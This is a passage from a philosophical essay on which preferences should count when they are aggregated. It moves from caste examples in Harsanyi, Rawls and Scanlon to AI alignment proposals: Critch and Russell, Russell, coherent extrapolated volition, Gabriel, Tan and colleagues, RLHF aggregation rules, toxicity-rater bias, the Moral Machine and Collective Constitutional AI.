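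Such convictions often rest on false beliefs, for example that the low-born are unable to learn. Bailey thinks we reach moral intuitions by unconsciously combining moral principles with what we know about the world. If so, correcting people's beliefs about the low-born should change some of their intuitions about caste. But a high-caste person could accept that low-caste children are as clever as his own and still think people should stay in the caste they were born into. To say he is wrong, we need to judge that birth is a bad reason for giving someone less, which is a judgement about justice.

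Scanlon proposed a different test in *Contractualism and Utilitarianism* (1982). On his view, an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for free and informed agreement. We apply this test by comparing the objections that individuals could make, rather than by adding up everyone's gains and losses.

Moving from equality to caste would take a low member from 12 units to 2, and moving from caste to equality would take a high member from 16 to 6. Each would lose 10 units, but the low member has the stronger objection because he would end up much worse off. His objection is just as strong if there are fifty high members and still only five low ones, although the unfiltered total would then favour caste by 810 to 360.

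The high member may answer that no one can reasonably refuse him the deference he is due. A defender of Scanlon can reply that we are still deciding whether any deference is due to him, so he can't use that claim as a reason. The low member can't claim that equal standing is due to him either, but he has other complaints, such as poverty and humiliation. This improves on the totals in the table, where each structure supplied the standard for judging itself.

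Still, the test needs a view about which complaints are reasonable. Suppose a high member is so attached to deference that losing it would leave him with only 1 unit under equality. He would then be worse off than any low member is under caste. If we measure complaints by utility, his is the strongest, and he can reject equality. Scanlon would not measure them this way, since he distinguished the urgency of a claim from the strength of a preference. We must then judge that a person can reasonably object to poverty and humiliation but not to losing other people's deference. That judgement goes beyond the preferences, which is why the test gives a better answer than the sums do.

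### What justifies Rawls's starting point

Rawls has to answer a similar question. His original position yields principles of justice only because he has already decided what the parties know, how they choose and what they care about.

Harsanyi thought that his own model and Rawls's were almost identical, and that Rawls had simply made a mistake about rational choice. Rawls's parties use the maximin rule, which means choosing the option with the best worst outcome. Harsanyi considered this highly irrational. In a 1975 paper, he imagined someone choosing between a dull job in New York and a much better one in Chicago. To take the better job, the person would have to fly there, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, he must take the dull job, however small the risk of a crash.

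Rawls thought maximin suitable when we have no basis for estimating probabilities, can secure an acceptable minimum, and might otherwise end up with something intolerable. He did not recommend it for everyday choices, which answers the example about the plane. Other objections to giving the worst off absolute priority remain. Bailey points out that a society might have to close its opera house if this were the only way to give its poorest member an extra pat of butter. Harsanyi feared that policies based on maximin could lead to civil war. Fleurbaey and colleagues reply that economists have often used maximin to design taxes without getting extreme results, because taxing high earners too heavily would leave less to redistribute.

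In the caste illustration, maximin selects equality even if we count every preference, since the lowest utility is 6 under equality and 2 under caste. But if losing deference leaves the high members with 1 unit each, maximin selects caste. Rawls avoids this by comparing shares of primary goods instead of utilities. His list includes the social conditions for self-respect, but not the deference of inferiors. He arrives at equality because he has already decided that citizens have a claim to equal standing but not to other people's submission.

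In a note to his chapter in Fleurbaey and colleagues, Riley complains that Rawls hardly explains why his priorities are compelling, except by claiming that they fit the considered convictions of democratic citizens. The complaint is fair if Rawls wanted to persuade someone who believes in caste. The original position hides each person's caste because Rawls thought birth should not affect people's prospects, so someone who thinks it should has no reason to accept the choices made there.

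Rawls openly started with a moral view of citizens as free and equal, and did not claim to derive it from what people want. He has to defend that view, but he can use it to decide which interests count without arguing in a circle. A utilitarian who promises to work from preferences alone can't answer the charge of circularity this way.

The political philosopher Michael Sandel argued in *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982) that Rawls had also taken the community for granted. Rawls treated people's talents as in some sense a common asset, so he let the talented earn more only on terms that benefit the least advantaged. Sandel objected that even if a surgeon doesn't deserve all the rewards of her skill, her fellow citizens don't necessarily have a better claim to them than anyone else. He thought Rawls needed a community whose members already owed something to one another. But Rawls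 described people as choosing their aims and attachments, which makes it hard to explain obligations they never chose.

This criticism seems right about the difference principle, but a shared way of life would be a poor replacement for Rawls's principles here. The ten people might share a religion, a history and a strong sense of belonging, and all of these might support caste. Sandel later clarified that he did not want a community's prevailing values to decide what was just. He thought that rights depend on the moral worth of the purposes they serve, and we again can't judge that worth by counting preferences.

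Deciding who belongs to the community can also change the result. If only high members count, caste wins by 80 to 30. A utilitarian would refuse to count this way, because the low members have preferences too. He has a clear advantage over Rawls here, since he can include anyone who can have preferences. Rawls first worked out his principles for a closed society, which people enter by birth and leave by death, and he took its membership as given.

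Suppose five migrant labourers also work for the ten citizens, and there are 60 units of goods to share. An equal share is 6 units if only the citizens belong to the community, and 4 if the labourers belong too. The ten citizens might vote unanimously to keep the community as it is. If all fifteen people voted, the labourers could express their preferences too, but whoever invited them to vote would already have treated them as members.

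## Harsanyi's theorem in theories of AI alignment

Anyone who designs a machine to serve a group has to decide who belongs to the group. The machine will act on the members' preferences and will take account of anyone else only if the members care about them. This decision is part of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human intentions and values. In the 2010s, some alignment researchers adopted a rule from Harsanyi for combining several people's preferences.

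*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains an argument that applies Harsanyi's theorem to AI by putting a machine in society's place. If the machine and the people it serves meet the theorem's conditions, the machine must maximise a weighted sum of those people's utilities. The Pareto condition seems even easier to defend here than for a society, because people who buy a machine together have no reason to accept one policy if another would suit all of them better.

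### Alice and Bob bet on a cake

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) showed that the argument fails if a machine's "principals" (the people, companies or states it serves) have different beliefs. In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0, and neither cares what colour it is. But Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, while Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

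If the robot always halves the cake, each of them gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy. Yet no robot that gives their utilities fixed weights will follow it. Whatever the cake's colour, such a robot halves it if the weights are equal and gives Alice all of it if she has more than two-thirds of the total weight.

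To carry out the policy both people prefer, the robot has to multiply each person's weight by the probability that person had assigned to what the robot later saw. The table shows the totals for a red cake when both start with a weight of 1.

| Division | Fixed weights | Alice's weight × 0.9, Bob's × 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 30 | 27 |
| Half each | 40 | 20 |
| All to Bob | 30 | 3 |

Alice now counts nine times as much as Bob. If a second red cake arrived, and both had thought the colours were independent, she would count 81 times as much. If Alice and Bob had had the same beliefs, the robot would have multiplied both weights by the same number, and Harsanyi's fixed weights would have been correct. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, a forerunner from January 2017, already contained that result.

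Alice and Bob's agreement is weak support for the bet, because at least one of them must be wrong about the chances. If red and green are equally likely, each gets an average of 15 from the bet, compared with 20 from sharing. Harsanyi corrected preferences for mistakes of fact, so he could have refused to count a preference for this bet. But Critch and Russell assumed that Alice and Bob know each other's opinions and still disagree. A designer with no better information about the cake can't correct their beliefs.

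The rule is the same whatever people's preferences are about. Suppose a machine serves X and Y, and X wants Y to suffer. If X is better at forecasting the weather, each correct forecast gives more weight to his wish for Y to suffer. Critch and Russell were describing partners who choose a policy together, so Y could refuse to buy a machine on those terms. The man in the square cannot refuse if the crowd buys the machine without him. In this theory, a preference counts because its owner is a principal, and the list of principals is one of the assumptions.

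### Russell on sadism, envy and pride

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) proposed a design based on human preferences in general. He restated its three principles in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*: the machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Russell rejected the simpler idea of a machine loyal only to its owner, who might care nothing for other people. The review *Russell’s Human Compatible* criticises him for insisting that we can't allow such machines.

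Read literally, the first principle covers the spectators' enjoyment in the square, but Russell suggested that a machine might give "little or no weight" to sadism and malice. He also asked whether it should treat envy and pride the same way. He thought that hostility comes less from sadism than from envy, resentment and pride, and retold a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, fields, animals and one of his children in a flood. The farmer told Sachs that he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children.

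Envy has the same mathematical effect as sadism. Let *a* and *b* be Alice's and Bob's own well-being, and suppose that Bob minds being behind Alice with a strength of *e*. His utility is then

b − e·(a − b) = (1 + e)·b − e·a.

Alice's well-being has a negative coefficient in Bob's utility, so his utility rises when her well-being falls. If Alice is proud of being ahead of Bob, his well-being likewise has a negative coefficient in her utility.

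Russell doubted that a machine could remove envy reliably, because people who envy someone may also care about him. Suppose that Alice cares about Bob with a strength of 0.5, but is worse off than he is and envies him with a strength of 0.25. Her utility is

a + 0.5·b − 0.25·(b − a) = 1.25·a + 0.25·b.

Since the unit of Alice's utility is arbitrary, she makes exactly the same choices as a woman who feels no envy and cares about Bob with a strength of 0.2. If the machine ignores envy, it should credit Alice with a concern of 0.5 and the other woman with 0.2, but it can't tell from their choices which woman it is observing. The same problem arose with the drinks seller, because nobody could tell how much of his 0.4 was malice.

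Russell also worried that envy and pride might be essential to self-esteem, since people's sense of worth depends partly on their standing in a group. He was therefore more hesitant than Harsanyi, who excluded envy and resentment along with sadism. His hesitation seems right, because Maya's complaint that the second firm pays Paul more because he is a man fits the formula for envy, and a machine that ignored everything that fits it would ignore her complaint too.

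He stressed that a well-designed machine will not copy the people it observes, even if it learns about the preferences of "sadistic demons". This is a good answer to the fear that an AI system will pick up our vices. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* addresses the same fear by suggesting that developers filter out human feedback that could select for spite. But a machine without malice could still help a sadist because he wants help, so we need a separate reason not to count his wish.

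Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* quotes Russell as saying that if someone's deeply held religious belief requires killing you, your right to life trumps the belief "every time". He was relying on a right, not only on your wanting to live more than the believer wants you dead, since if only strength of preference mattered, enough believers could outweigh you. He supported the right by appealing to what "we'd say", and most people would agree. But a machine whose only objective is to realise preferences has to treat the right as one more preference, unless its designers add it as a separate limit.

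### Coherent extrapolated volition and the calm sadist

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a filter based on what people would want after reflection. He argued that a very powerful AI should first work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they hope to be, and had spent longer growing up together. It should then act where these wishes agree.

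Knowing more corrects preferences that rest on factual mistakes. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in Yudkowsky's sense he wants box B. Harsanyi treated Ron's choice of medicine in the same way.

Fred also wants to kill Steve. He says that Steve hurts people, but he made up this reason and actually hates Steve. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If the AI works out that this hope would grow over the years, and that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by his earlier self, it leaves the murder out of his volition. This goes beyond correcting factual errors, because Fred would reject his hatred even if he knew everything about Steve. The standard is still Fred's own, since it comes from his wishes about what kind of person to be.

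The calm spectator has no such wishes. He knows what the humiliation does to the man, has thought about it for as long as he likes, and is content to be someone who enjoys it. Yudkowsky would also have the AI check whether a person wants a particular desire included in his volition, and the spectator does. Growing up further with other people might well change him, and Yudkowsky hoped to capture the social influences that contribute to niceness. But if the AI includes those influences because they make people nicer, its designers have already decided that niceness is better than cruelty. If it includes every influence, two thousand spectators who grow up together might encourage one another to enjoy the humiliation.

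Even if the spectator's wish survives, the AI acts on it only if it coheres with other people's wishes, meaning that many people agree on it and few strongly object, rather than simply adding it to a total. A strong and settled preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak and confused one held by 60%, so coherence isn't a majority vote. Yudkowsky also required more agreement to make something specific happen than to prevent it, and wanted the AI to stop or call a programmer if people's wishes were too chaotic to work out. These rules would protect the man in the square if most people, after reflection, would object to his treatment. If almost everyone wanted the spectacle and he alone objected, his protection would depend on the weight of one strong objection, and Yudkowsky described such weights only as matters of degree.

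This approach treats preferences as legitimate if people would endorse them on reflection, which is appealing because designers don't impose their own values. *What I Think, If Not Why* describes the aim as finding what has the most coherent support among the reflective equilibria that the whole human species might reach. But a high-caste person can reflect for a long time and still think that birth should settle people's place, as we saw with Rawls's use of reflective equilibrium. If low-caste people had learned to agree with him, the extrapolated wishes of both groups might cohere around caste. Yudkowsky allowed the procedure to rewrite or replace itself if people's extrapolated wishes favoured that, but a procedure that began with only the high caste's wishes could also end by approving of itself. Beginning with all of humankind is a good choice, but the designers have to make it before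 they extrapolate anything.

### Gabriel's fair principles

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, followed Hume in holding that a person can be fully informed, reason well about how to get what he wants, and still want to harm somebody. Some philosophers think rationality also requires worthwhile aims, so that spending one's life counting blades of grass would be irrational. Gabriel believed that people disagree too much about which aims are worthwhile for this requirement to guide AI.

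Gabriel also considered aligning AI with people's interests, such as health, education and security, instead of their preferences. This would exclude much cruelty, because a system that respected everyone's interests would be less likely to harm anyone. But stealing may be in my interest even though I'm not entitled to steal, and punishing an innocent man to prevent a riot may be in a society's interest. Gabriel concluded that we need principles for weighing people's claims, and for deciding whether future people and animals have any.

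Nor did he think that a better way of adding things up would supply those principles. He gave several reasons:

- Preferences are a poor guide to what people really want or deserve, since some are malicious and others have adapted to hardship.
- Maximising their satisfaction ignores how it is distributed.
- People's rankings are often inconsistent, and change with the way someone describes the options.
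- Kenneth Arrow and others have proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet a few mild conditions together.

The list mixes different kinds of problems. Harsanyi's theorem avoids Arrow's result by using strengths of preference that we can compare between people, and we could at least try to repair inconsistent rankings. Malice and distribution are more serious problems for Harsanyi, because they remain even if everyone's preferences are consistent and we can compare their utilities perfectly.

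Gabriel proposed that we look for principles that people can accept as fair even though they disagree about morality. Following Rawls, he thought that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not expect to convince everyone with reason and evidence, and that building that theory into powerful machines would let some people dominate others. He described three ways of finding fair principles.

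One approach is to look for principles that people already share for different reasons, such as human rights. Most societies accept that individuals deserve some protection from violence, which would cover the worst things a crowd could do to the man in the square. Rights to food or health care would give an AI system more guidance but have less support. People can also endorse the same principle but disagree about what it means. Gabriel cited a review of 84 ethical codes for AI that found convergence on five principles, including justice and privacy, but differences in how people interpreted them. The largest share of the codes came from companies, and Africa and South America were among the under-represented regions.

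Human rights also raise a problem about consensus. Gabriel thought that designers may have to build in limits on oppressive practices, even widely supported ones. That seems right, but then local agreement isn't enough, and someone has to judge which practices are oppressive. Gabriel turned to global agreement to settle this, but he would need another standard if the whole world accepted an oppressive practice such as deference to the high-born.

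His second method is Rawls's veil of ignorance. Gabriel thought that people who didn't know their own position or beliefs would want AI to be safe, would rule out actions that benefit nobody, and would probably want humans to keep some control. They might also insist that AI benefit the world's worst-off people before it counts as aligned. The veil is justified by Rawls's view of citizens as free and equal, which Gabriel openly took as his starting point.

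The third method is to let people discuss and vote on principles. Their endorsement would give the principles a legitimacy that a philosopher's argument can't. But we would first have to decide whether individuals or states should vote and by what method, and Gabriel admitted that the paradoxes of social choice might return here and start a regress. A vote could also endorse an injustice, as one held in a caste society would have. Gabriel warned against tying AI too closely to present morality, since people in the past accepted serious injustices.

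### Three objections to aggregation

Tan and colleagues went further than Gabriel and argued that alignment should not aim to combine people's preferences at all. Their practical objection is that people who collect preferences often don't know which kind they have collected. A welfare preference concerns how one's own life goes, while an all-things-considered preference includes moral and legal judgements. They thought that Harsanyi's theorem applies most intuitively to welfare preferences. But the theorem holds for both kinds, so restricting it to welfare preferences is already a filter, very much like Dworkin's.

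Suppose a company asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that could generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. The company may learn how to increase users' immediate enjoyment, but not whether it should build the model. Tan and colleagues suggested giving copyright holders a veto. We could defend the veto in Scanlon's terms, as respect for people who have a claim to their work, or as a policy that everyone would prefer once they understood its benefits and drawbacks.

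The veto is a sensible idea, but it depends on who holds a copyright. Suppose a writer died sixty years ago. If copyright lasts for seventy years after death, her grandchildren can forbid the model to use her stories, but if it lasts for fifty, nobody can. The length of the term doesn't change what the users or the grandchildren want. We therefore need to know what copyright law ought to be before we can use the veto as a filter.

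Tan and colleagues also suggested that where people disagree sharply about harm, we might put all the weight on whoever objects most strongly. This would protect a minority from an insensitive majority. But if we measure objections by utility, the strongest may come from a high-caste man who can't bear to lose other people's deference. The rule therefore needs a standard for which objections count, as Scanlon's test does.

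Their political objection is that no developer that could realistically build an impartial machine has an incentive to do so. Even companies with a public mission have to raise capital and obey their home governments. An AI system that planned for the whole of humanity would also concentrate enormous power, and its creators' values would probably prevail. Tan and colleagues add that such planning is computationally intractable, for much the same reasons Austrian economists gave against central planning.

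These are strong reasons against building the machine, but weaker ones against aggregation as a standard of what is right. Tan and colleagues themselves distinguished such a standard from a procedure for meeting it. A utilitarian can use that distinction to reject the central planner too, on the grounds that dispersed power and simple rules would maximise utility better.

The most basic objection is to the standard itself. A person may be unable to rank two very different careers, in which case no single number represents how much she wants each. Comparing different people is harder still. If A's refusal to wear a mask saves him some inconvenience but makes B severely ill, we should obviously give B's preference more weight. Tan and colleagues accepted such comparisons but thought each needs a moral justification, which utility theory can't provide. Harsanyi would have answered that imaginative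 empathy is enough in the case of the mask, and he may be right. It is less clear how empathy would help with the wish for deference, since a judge can vividly feel a proud man's hurt and still not know whether it should count.

### Standards negotiated for social roles

Tan and colleagues proposed aligning each AI system with standards suited to its social role instead of aggregating preferences. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate these standards. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A personal assistant should help its user without harming or endangering other people. If an angry user wants to hurt someone, a good assistant might try to talk him out of it, and it might refuse if he asks it to do the harm.

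This standard handles the case of the square well. If the organiser asks his assistant to arrange the humiliation, the assistant can refuse without measuring anybody's enjoyment, so the size of the crowd makes no difference. The spectators keep their taste for humiliation, and the assistant can still help them with other things, such as booking opera tickets. The standard restricts what the system does for people, much as Rawls's principles restrict how people may pursue their aims.

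The wish for deference is a harder case, because roles differ between societies. Suppose X asks his assistant to write house rules requiring low-born staff to use the back door. In a caste society, people might agree that a good assistant, like a good servant, respects rank. To say that they have agreed on the wrong standard, we need to specify what makes an agreement fair.

Tan and colleagues described two kinds of condition, and on the thinner one, an agreement is fair if it meets some symmetry requirements and everybody gains compared with a fair starting position. In the ten-person example, the high members will refuse equality if negotiations start from caste, because they would lose by it, and the low members will refuse caste if negotiations start from equality, for the same reason. Each arrangement survives when it is the starting point, so the result depends almost entirely on which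 starting point is fair.

Tan and colleagues preferred the other kind of condition, which requires that the standards be justifiable to everyone affected, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. This deals with caste much better, provided that wanting deference isn't a reasonable ground. They left open both the choice between the conditions and what makes an objection reasonable. They therefore base legitimacy on fair agreement, but justifying this depends on a theory of fairness that they pointed to but did not supply.

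Tan and colleagues thought that when people can't agree, designers could sometimes use the standards those people would have agreed to. In other cases each party could run its own system, as long as the systems do little harm to anyone else. But we have to know what counts as harm. If Lewd's assistant writes him erotic stories, Prude may mind as much as Vera minds smoke. Most people would say that only Vera is harmed, but that judgment depends on a view about whose business the stories are. Where systems do serious harm to others, Tan and colleagues hoped that people would at least negotiate minimal safety standards.

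They argued that people will find it easier to agree on standards for particular systems than on a single scale for comparing everyone's preferences. This is plausible, since drivers with very different religions agree about red lights. But negotiation may not avoid the political problem that Tan and colleagues raised for aggregation, because the companies that build AI systems can also use their power in negotiations. They saw this danger and called for democratic bodies with authority over AI. They also wrote that aligning systems with standards we would endorse together requires making sure that a "we" exists, which leaves open whether that "we" includes the migrant labourers in the earlier example.

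In 2025, Gabriel and Keeling presented alignment as the fair treatment of claims. Tan and colleagues had cited an earlier version of this work as an explicitly political view of alignment that makes a similar case against ranking all consequences on a single scale. Framing alignment in terms of claims includes the distinction Harsanyi needed between what X gains from Y's suffering and what X may ask of other people. It also shows that we need a standard for valid claims, which a list of preferences doesn't contain.

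Other researchers have kept aggregation and studied its rules more closely. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey work that applies the mathematics of voting to language models. They describe alignment as partly a problem of finding fair principles for including people's different values, much as Gabriel does. But most of the methods they cover use only the proportion of people who prefer one response to another. If 70% of people prefer a response, these methods treat that preference the same way whether people find the response more accurate or enjoy seeing it insult someone.

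## Which preferences count when AI systems are trained on human judgements

To calculate such a percentage, a company has to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and which answers to keep. Each decision can exclude preferences, and so can the rule for combining the answers. The company may also write principles that apply whatever the percentage is.

### From a rater's choice to a score

Developers usually train language models on people's judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Suppose a user wants a speech for a colleague's leaving party, and the model can write one that mocks the colleague's stammer or an affectionate one. RLHF has four steps.

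1. The company recruits people as raters, writes their instructions, and chooses the requests and responses they will see.
2. Each rater reads a request with two responses and picks the better one.
3. The company fits a reward model, a program that gives every response a score.
4. The company trains the language model to write high-scoring responses more often, without drifting too far from how it wrote before.

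In the third step, the company looks for scores r that make

1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

as close as possible to the share of raters who prefer A to B. If 70% prefer the mocking speech, its score is about 0.85 higher than the other's. If 90% prefer it, the gap is about 2.2. In the fourth step, the new probability of a response is ideally proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β·r), where β sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose the model was originally as likely to write one speech as the other, and 70% of raters prefer the mockery. With β at 1, the trained model writes the mocking speech 70% of the time. With β at 3, it does so 93% of the time, and the other raters have almost no influence on what users see.

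The colleague isn't a rater, so his wish not to be mocked, like the starving foreigner's needs, counts only through the raters' external preferences.

The instructions can matter as much as the choice of raters. If the company asks which speech is funnier, 70% of raters may choose the mocking one. If it asks which speech they would read out in front of the colleague, the same raters with the same tastes may choose the affectionate one. The company could also delete the comparison because it doesn't want to train on jokes about disability. All these decisions filter preferences, as Harsanyi's exclusion of malice does, though the company may have made some of them to save money or avoid spam.

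Halpern and colleagues add that standard RLHF treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one right answer. This assumption is fair when raters check arithmetic but poor when they disagree about whether mockery is acceptable.

### What a better aggregation rule can repair

Suppose the model can also write a dull speech, and 100 raters compare all three. Sixty rank the mocking speech first, the affectionate one second and the dull one third. The other forty rank the affectionate speech first, the dull one second and the mocking one third.

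| Speech | Average share who prefer it to another speech | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|
| Mocking | 60% | 2 |
| Affectionate | 70% | 1 |
| Dull | 20% | 0 |

With enough comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score, RLHF ranks responses by the middle column. This is the Borda rule, an eighteenth-century voting method that favours broadly acceptable responses, so the affectionate speech wins. But according to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers first replace the raters' individual judgements on each pair with the majority's choice. RLHF then ranks responses by the last column, and the mocking speech wins.

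The Borda rule protects the colleague here because forty raters dislike the mockery. If all hundred ranked it first, it would win under both rules. Adding near-copies of the mocking speech can also easily remove the protection. Suppose the model writes four almost identical mocking speeches, and raters are evenly split between any two of them. Each mocking speech then averages (0.6 + 0.6 + 3 × 0.5)/5 = 54%, while the affectionate speech averages (4 × 0.4 + 1)/5 = 52%. The mockery wins although no rater's preferences have changed. Developers can correct for this by giving less weight to responses that have many near-copies, provided they can tell when two responses are nearly the same.

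A practical reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared, so it relies on features that responses share. Researchers have proved that training a simple model of this kind can violate the Pareto condition by giving the lower score to a response that every rater prefers. This can happen because the model fits one set of feature weights to all the comparisons at once, and the best overall fit may get a unanimous comparison wrong.

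Comparisons also leave out how much people care. If the raters split evenly, they may all be nearly indifferent, or half may feel strongly one way and half the other. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons from each rater instead of one can be enough to tell these cases apart. A developer could then choose a response worth 2 units to everyone over one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, though a plain sum rates them equally. Measuring intensity better is an improvement, but it also means measuring the enjoyment of the crowd in the square more accurately.

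Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) proved in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that RLHF with anonymous raters has the same average effect on people's welfare as picking a rater at random for each request and answering as that rater would. The proof assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features and that users' requests resemble the ones raters saw. Under these assumptions, a group that supplies 5% of the judgements on a request has 5% of the say, even if it includes half of the people the answer affects. A company therefore sets how much people's preferences count when it recruits raters, whether or not it realises this.

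Wojtowicz and colleagues also worked out how to set a floor on each person's welfare. The designer maximises total welfare subject to these floors, which amounts to giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below theirs. They tried this on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language model responses. Both ordinary RLHF and maximising total welfare without floors left some people worse off than choosing between responses at random would have. Floors limited these losses but also reduced average welfare.

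A floor protects the spectators who want to see the man in the square humiliated, as well as the man himself. Suppose the machine decides only whether to arrange the humiliation, and the floor requires that nobody end up worse off than if it tossed a coin. Always refusing would leave every spectator below the floor, and always agreeing would leave the man below it. The machine can meet everyone's floor only by tossing the coin, so it humiliates him half the time. A machine with other decisions to make could offer the spectators opera tickets instead, but it would still have to compensate them for leaving him alone. Giving a floor only to the man would solve the problem, but the designer would need a reason for treating him and the spectators differently.

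### Raters' beliefs about race

Developers also use human judgements to train programs that detect "toxic" text, meaning text that is hateful, abusive or offensive. These programs can remove posts in large numbers, so bias in the raters' judgements can determine what other people may say.

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, tested whether raters' beliefs are related to their labels. In the first of two studies, 641 Americans, 85% of them white and 13% Black, rated the same 15 social media posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swearing. The raters also completed an established scale measuring denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities. Those who scored higher found the prejudiced posts less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. They were also more likely to call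 the posts in African American English racist, but that correlation was only 0.09.

The second study was closer to how companies collect labels, with 173 raters, 571 posts and six ratings per post. High scorers again found the prejudiced posts less offensive and less racist, and conservative raters found the posts in African American English more offensive and more racist. These are associations among American online workers, and they don't show that the beliefs caused the labels. But a company that asks whether a post is racist will get different answers from different people.

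Sap and colleagues then tested PerspectiveAPI, a widely used commercial detector. Its toxicity scores for prejudiced posts correlated at 0.29 with high scorers' racism ratings and at 0.17 with low scorers' ratings. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and they called this part of the work a pilot, so it is much weaker evidence than the ratings themselves.

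One remedy is to screen the raters. Sap and colleagues mention earlier datasets whose creators chose raters for their liberal views. Screening removes more than Harsanyi's exclusion would, since someone who plays down racism may be a good judge of whether a recipe is clear. It may not work either, because researchers found bias against African American English in some of these datasets too. Sap and colleagues also suggest recruiting raters who speak the dialect, or telling raters that it isn't offensive in itself, and either seems better than screening.

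Developers could instead train a separate reward model for each group of raters and give users the one that suits them. Halpern and colleagues describe this as one of several ways to serve people who disagree. It works well for disagreements about humour or length. But people who see nothing wrong with the prejudiced posts would get a model that agrees with them, and the people the posts insult would have no say in that model.

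### Age and status in the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine was an online survey in which players decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. In 2018, Awad and colleagues published the results from about 40 million decisions made in 233 countries and territories. Players strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to save people of high status, for example executives rather than homeless people.

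In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry ruled out acting on two of these preferences. Its ninth rule forbids cars in unavoidable accidents to distinguish between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution, although it lets programmers try to reduce the number of injuries. The rule would apply however many people wanted cars to spare the young, though the commission was not overruling the survey, whose results appeared after it reported.

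Neither the preference for saving the young nor the preference for saving executives has to involve malice or a factual mistake. A utilitarian can defend saving the young without mentioning the survey, since young people usually have more years to lose. The preference for executives is harder to defend, and it resembles X's wish for deference because it ranks people's lives by their social position. The German rule excludes both preferences because it gives everyone the same claim to protection. Someone could accept that reasoning for status but doubt it for age.

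Wojtowicz and colleagues used Moral Machine answers as test data and described each player's preferences by weights on features of the people at risk. In such a model, a designer could follow the German rule by setting everyone's weights for age and status to zero before adding up the preferences. This takes one line of code, but the designer needs the rule to know which weights to remove. In 2021 the German parliament wrote a similar ban into its road traffic law, so elected politicians are now accountable for it.

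### Anthropic's public constitution

Companies can also write principles for their models, and some have asked the public to help. In Constitutional AI, a method developed by the AI company Anthropic, a model compares responses using a written list of principles, called a constitution. These comparisons replace human ones in training the model to be harmless. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a paper on alignment and law, makes the fair point that the public can read and debate such a list more easily than the choices of anonymous raters. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, let members of the public write and vote on the principles.

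The researchers recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They could not balance it by race because they relied on a survey firm's categories. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, since pilots without this condition had produced unusable answers. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

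The researchers removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, irrelevant, incomprehensible, hateful or offensive, which left 275. Most of these reasons were practical. For example, they removed the demand that AI report illegal activity because a constitution can't give a chatbot the means to do that. Only the rule against hateful and offensive statements resembles Harsanyi's exclusion, and it relied on the researchers' judgement of content.

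The researchers used participants' votes to choose among the remaining statements. Software sorted participants by opinion into two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second group that did. If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agreed, the score was 0.77. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller agreed, it was 0.57. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, so the second statement would fail even though about 83% of all participants agreed with it.

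*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". This is only partly fair, because the smaller group could block what the larger one wanted. But a minority too small or scattered to form its own group cannot do this. If a principle would harm 5% of each group and everybody else supports it, its score is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90, and it passes easily.

The cut-off was based mainly on the length of Anthropic's existing constitution, not on how much agreement a principle ought to have. That constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, and Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They did this so that the training method would work without changes and the two resulting models would be comparable. If Anthropic's constitution had been longer, less popular principles would have been included.

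Some statements, such as that AI should have emotions or be an ordained minister, failed because few people liked them. Two others failed because the groups disagreed. One put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other put individual liberty and responsibility above collective welfare. The final list includes principles for the common good, for human rights and against cruelty, but does not rank them. The researchers left conflicts between principles to the model and acknowledged that people would need to give such conflicts much more attention. The public constitution therefore does not settle cases like the square, where maximising the total would violate the victim's rights.

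The researchers had also written 21 statements as examples for participants. The final principles against "torture, slavery, or cruelty" and for human rights closely follow two of these, both inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution, which draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Participants supported these principles with their votes but did not come up with them. The researchers' statements about marginalised communities and non-Western perspectives did not make the final list.

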